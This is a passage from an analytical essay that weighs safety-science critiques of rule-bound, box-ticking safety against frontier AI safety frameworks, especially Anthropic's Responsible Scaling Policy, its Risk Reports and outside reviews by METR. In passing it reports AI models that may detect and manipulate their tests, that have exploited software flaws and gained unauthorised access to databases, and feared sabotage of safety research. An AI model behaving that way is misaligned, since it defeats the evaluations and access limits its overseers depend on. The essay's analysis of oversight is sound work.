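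The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Hollnagel has called Safety-II a new perspective rather than a new practice, which may excuse its lack of methods. But supporters who say it makes work safer need to show that it does. They can fairly object to the injury rate as a test, because chance and under-reporting affect it so much. They could still count serious injuries over a long period, or check whether the controls on dangerous jobs are in place more often.

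Some of Dekker's closest collaborators agree, and make the same criticism of safety science as a whole. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, write that reviews find many publications on any safety theory but very few evaluations of whether it works, and that most of those evaluations are poor. The field therefore lacks "an empirical basis on which to prefer any way of managing safety". They name Safety-II and resilience engineering among the theories that industry adopted before anyone had tested them. They say the same of safety cases, which regulators in aviation, rail, oil and nuclear power rely on, although there is little or no research on whether they make systems safer.

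So Cooper's demand for evidence applies to established methods as well as new ones. But removing a rule by mistake can do more harm than keeping one by mistake. Keeping a useless form wastes some time every week, while removing a useful isolation procedure could kill someone.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the choice itself. In a 2020 essay she argued that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little resemblance to the work of safety engineers, who analyse hazards while designing an aircraft or a reactor and don't only explain accidents afterwards. In her alternative, "Safety III", accidents are failures to control hazards, and designers, managers and regulators should build a system that stays out of dangerous states without relying on operators to rescue it. Dekker could accept much of this, because he objects to paperwork that doesn't control anything. In their manifesto, Rae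 and colleagues also criticise Leveson's own accident model. They write that it has hardly changed since 2004 despite many applications, and that nobody has found a case in which it and Hollnagel's rival model make different predictions that a study could test.

### What a Safety-II professional does differently

In a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, more than 60% in every country performed the same 22 tasks, including checking compliance, writing procedures, inspecting workplaces and investigating accidents. Provan and colleagues cite the survey in *Safety II professionals* and report no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve their organisations' safety outcomes. They want the job to be anticipating how risk is changing and getting people to act before anyone is harmed.

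If the crew in a shallow confined space worked without the required harness, a professional who monitors compliance would record the violation and remind them of the rule. A Safety-II professional would spend time with the crew on ordinary days, learn why they leave the harness off, and take the conflict to the manager who sets the schedule. The result could be more time, different equipment, or an exemption for spaces too shallow to fall into. It could also be a firm instruction to wear the harness, if the professional finds a danger the crew has missed.

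Dekker and Pitzer also suggest that the organisation as a whole keep discussing risk when everything looks safe, and give somebody enough authority and resources to challenge the accepted view. It should also resist what they call "distancing through differencing", where people dismiss another company's accident because its equipment or managers were different.

All this is sensible, but Provan and colleagues admit that professionals are confused about how to put Safety-II into practice, especially about when to enforce the plan and when to support departing from it. Their paper bases its proposals on theory and earlier research, and does not report a company that adopted them and became safer.

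### Could a capacity index become a numbers game?

Dekker and the lawyer Michael Tooma proposed a capacity index that builds on the due diligence Australian law requires of company officers. Officers must keep their knowledge of safety up to date, understand the operation and its hazards, provide resources, make sure the company responds to information about risks and meets its legal duties, and verify that all this happens. Such an index has an advantage over the injury rate because a company can examine its capacities even in a year when nobody gets hurt, and hiding an injury doesn't improve the score.

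The index could still become a numbers game. If a client awards contracts based on it, contractors have as much reason to make their scores look good as they had with their injury rates. Suppose one component counts how often workers stop a job because they think it's unsafe. A manager with a target of ten stoppages a month can ask each crew to stop for something trivial, and the count won't measure whether anyone would stop an expensive job under pressure. Knowledge, resources and verification are easiest to prove with training records, budget lines and audit reports, which are the documents Dekker distrusts.

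In *Brave New World*, Carsten Busch describes a precedent, a typology of organisational cultures by the sociologist Ron Westrum. It began as a description, then became a tool for self-evaluation, an audit tool, and finally a certification scheme that clients used when awarding work. Busch is broadly sympathetic to the newer approaches, but he expects the same to happen to their vocabulary and imagines checklists for work-as-done and certificates in resilience. He also worries about tribalism, with converts rejecting older methods because they are old. Near-miss reporting can be a bureaucratic exercise, as Dekker says, but Busch points out that this doesn't make all of it useless.

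A company could reduce the danger by using the index for its own learning, not for bonuses or tenders, and by having people who know the work check the answers by talking to crews. Even then, better scores on the index would need to go with fewer deaths, a test the injury rate failed in Hallowell's construction data.

### Taking rules away

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths tested Dekker's diagnosis with researchers from his laboratory by letting some stores drop the company's own safety rules while others kept them. Supporters of Safety Differently often cite the experiment, but it evidently hasn't settled the question for researchers, since Lim and colleagues still called removing clutter untested in 2025.

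A trial of this size would be unlikely to settle the question anyway. Suppose there were two groups of ten stores, each group with 1,000 full-time employees and an expected 40 recordable injuries a year. If removing the rules in one group raised its true injury rate by a quarter, the expected counts would be 50 and 40, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The problem is far worse with deaths. Even at one death per 100,000 workers a year, the top of the range Dekker gives for Britain, a group of 1,000 would average one death a century.

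Such a trial can still show whether staff notice hazards sooner or managers spend less time on paperwork, and a large rise in injuries would show up quickly. But most supermarket injuries are strains, cuts and falls, which staff see often enough to learn from. An oil company would learn very little from a supermarket trial about which well-control procedures it could safely drop.

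## Are frontier AI safety frameworks becoming box-ticking?

An oil company that wants to drop a procedure can consult decades of accident reports. Frontier AI companies have no such record for the disasters that worry them most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging the company's safety research. They wrote their frontier safety frameworks to manage these dangers in advance. In a typical framework, a company names the catastrophes it wants to prevent, describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and sets out the safeguards such a model would need.

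Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and all of them were voluntary.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, report on new frontier models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has followed California's example. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must write a safety and security framework.

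*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Norway regulated its fish farms in much the same way, and the farms responded with elaborate procedures. AI companies could do the same. But SB 53 also gives them a reason to write less. A company must follow whatever framework it publishes, so every specific promise carries a legal risk, and its lawyers may prefer a vague one.

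Anthropic responds to the new laws with public documents that include a Frontier Compliance Framework, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) remains voluntary. Under version 3.4 of the RSP (2026), in effect since 8 July, separate documents cover any legal requirement that exceeds or differs from the policy. This lets Anthropic write the RSP for people who care about the risks rather than for a regulator. But the company also has to maintain two sets of documents about overlapping dangers, and its most ambitious aims are probably in the set that California can't enforce.

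### The commitments Anthropic gave up

The original RSP consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, Anthropic would not train or deploy it without a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The company activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined, but staff understood them to require protecting a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, from theft by state-backed hackers. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strictest standard of protection "currently not possible".

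Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It still promises to delay development in a few situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

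In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3 at Anthropic, gave his account of the change. He had helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Several of his complaints about the old policy seem to resemble Dekker's secondary effects, although Karnofsky does not make the comparison himself.

The closest parallel is with numbers games. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company. Karnofsky says he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A construction crew that loses its bonus when somebody reports an injury is in a similar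 position, because the people who have to report honestly are penalized for doing so.

He also warns that when staff find a requirement unreasonable, they may work hard to meet "its letter rather than its spirit". He presents this as a risk and gives no example of it at Anthropic. The company's 2024 self-review, which is on its page of RSP updates (Anthropic, 2026), comes closer to an example. In it, the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The delay broke the rule, but it let teams improve the tests and gave the company better information about its models.

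Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining in the policy's changelog that the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Karnofsky makes the broader point that the people who care most about safety often do the work such policies create, and may have to neglect more important work to comply. This is the problem Rae and Provan describe, in which safety work takes the place of the safety of work. But in the same self-review, Anthropic also reported a more serious lapse. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have underestimated the model. Anthropic judged the risk low, but in this case the rule required something useful and the company hadn't done it.

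Karnofsky's complaint about security fits Dekker's argument less well, because it is about priorities rather than paperwork. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures that make a model's weights harder to steal, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. This only partly resembles BP's attention to slips and falls while the larger danger was in the well, because limiting outgoing data acts directly on a real threat, and Karnofsky himself thinks it was a reasonable use of effort.

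### What the old policy achieved

The same account contains some of the best evidence against a purely bureaucratic reading of the RSP. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) without something very much like the RSP. Researchers developed its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because of pressure from the RSP. Deploying them took cooperation from teams with different managers and priorities. Some had to build the filters into the company's products, and others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked by mistake. A published goal, backed by the leadership, gave all of them a reason to help. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

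Writing a report was useful too. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, staff had to explain to the board and the public why they thought the safeguards were good enough. They gathered information from across the company and, according to Karnofsky, learned much more about where its defences were weakest. Since then, people proposing changes to a safeguard have often pointed out that they would have to justify them in the next update. The paperwork countered structural secrecy by bringing together knowledge that the organisation's divisions had kept apart.

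These are one insider's recollections, and he has an interest in showing that the policy did some good and that his revision improved it. Still, he criticises a system he helped to create, and he praises a target that Anthropic could reach. He thinks published goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. In his view, the security demanded at the higher levels seemed so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

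### "Flexibility to do nothing"

Critics can read the same history as a company escaping its promises. A commitment to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic dropped its commitment when its leadership thought models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. It had also loosened its rules in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, by changing the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't depend on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be right, but a standard doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can rewrite it just before having to meet it.

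Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, doubts that Anthropic's example is worth copying. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the standard Anthropic sets "still woefully inadequate". On this view, the problem with AI frameworks is that they constrain companies too little, and complaints about rigid rules are a convenient excuse to constrain them less.

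Karnofsky accepts part of this. He writes that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing", and that nothing in version 3 forces a company to write a good Risk Report or Roadmap. He defends version 3 by arguing that the old promise was worth little, because he doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long on its own under such a policy. The policy had also always allowed for revision. He hopes that outsiders will compare what companies publish, and that embarrassment will push the worse ones to improve.

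The Roadmap offers some early evidence. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. The result was measurable, although Anthropic measured it itself. Two goals it completed earlier in the year were easier to tick off, because they required it to launch some research projects and finish an internal report.

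### Can outsiders grade a framework?

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues published grades for the frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 criteria based on risk management in established safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from the 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not given a number for how much risk they would accept, or said at what level of capability they would stop development.

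Those omissions matter, because nobody can hold a company to a limit it never stated. But the grades measure documents, so a company could raise its score by hiring a good writer, while another with careful engineers and a short policy would do badly. The choice of criteria is also a problem, because Rae and colleagues found that safety science has little evidence that established safety management methods work. A high score would therefore show that an AI company resembles older industries on paper, but not that the resemblance prevents harm.

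Regulators could make the same mistake. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many employers responded to civil rights laws by setting up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Courts came to accept these as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. An AI framework could become symbolic too if officials check only that it exists and that the company followed its steps. Anthropic's policy provides for one review of roughly this kind. About once a year, a third party will check whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, and the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

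The policy also provides for outside experts to examine the reasoning in its Risk Reports, a more demanding check. METR has twice reviewed the section on automated research, which covers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to keep it safe. In May, METR (2026) found that the first report's section did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

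### Just under a factor of two

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, is 186 pages long, but some readers did learn something from it. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it didn't have to. He made this conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

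The public version was less frank about automated research than it could have been. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares it with the private version that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

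The factor of two matters because the RSP's threshold for automated research depends on a doubling in the rate of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold, and that the Risk Report understated the acceleration. Readers told "less than two" would think the company was further from the threshold than readers told "roughly two", although the evidence could hardly distinguish between the two estimates. Building companies invite the same error when they compare injury rates to one decimal place.

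The doubts left out of the public version also recall structural secrecy, although Anthropic, unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch, knew about the doubts and chose what to publish. Anthropic also controlled much of what METR could pass on. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the grounds for METR's conclusions.

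On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the RSP's threshold. Four days later, the company said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Karnofsky would predict this admission, since it no longer obliged Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, the main consequence is an outside review of any Risk Report that leaves out important information and covers a model that meets the threshold. But the new policy may not deserve much of the credit for the admission, because METR had just published its findings and a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

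Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This was more than its flexible policy seemed to require. However, the pause applied only to release, and the company can end it when it likes. In an essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that he wanted to slow AI development down, but he still called stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable.

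### Where the comparison breaks down

Dekker wrote about industries that had piled up rules for decades and already had few deaths. He and Pitzer accept that a new rule can help a great deal where safety is still poor. Frontier AI may be such a field, and its rules have hardly had time to accumulate. Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP in under three years, sometimes removing requirements as well as adding them. Removing the largest requirement was slow, though, and Karnofsky says he first pushed for the new version a year before it appeared.

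AI companies that want fewer rules are also in a different position from workers who do. A worker who takes off a harness in a shallow confined space risks his own life, which is one reason to take his judgement seriously. An AI company that drops a commitment gains time and money, while most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no say in the decision. Karnofsky saw first-hand the distortion he says a rule caused in the company's work, but he also speaks for the organisation that the rule was supposed to restrain.

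Dekker's alternative relies on what experienced people learn from ordinary days when things go right. That experience goes out of date quickly in AI, because each new model may be able to do things no earlier one could, and nobody has long experience of working with the next one. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests, in which case good behaviour in a test would reveal little about behaviour elsewhere.

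There is also no long series of accidents to count, although one is beginning. Singer and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. As companies report such incidents under SB 53, officials will be tempted to compare the totals, but a low total may mean either that a company is safe or that it isn't looking very hard for incidents.

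Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun to do this. His proposal would suit Dekker better than another document. Evaluators who are there every day could compare what a framework describes with what engineers do when a deadline is close, which a reviewer who receives a finished report cannot do. Anthropic chose to invite its evaluators, but Amodei wants legislation to require them.
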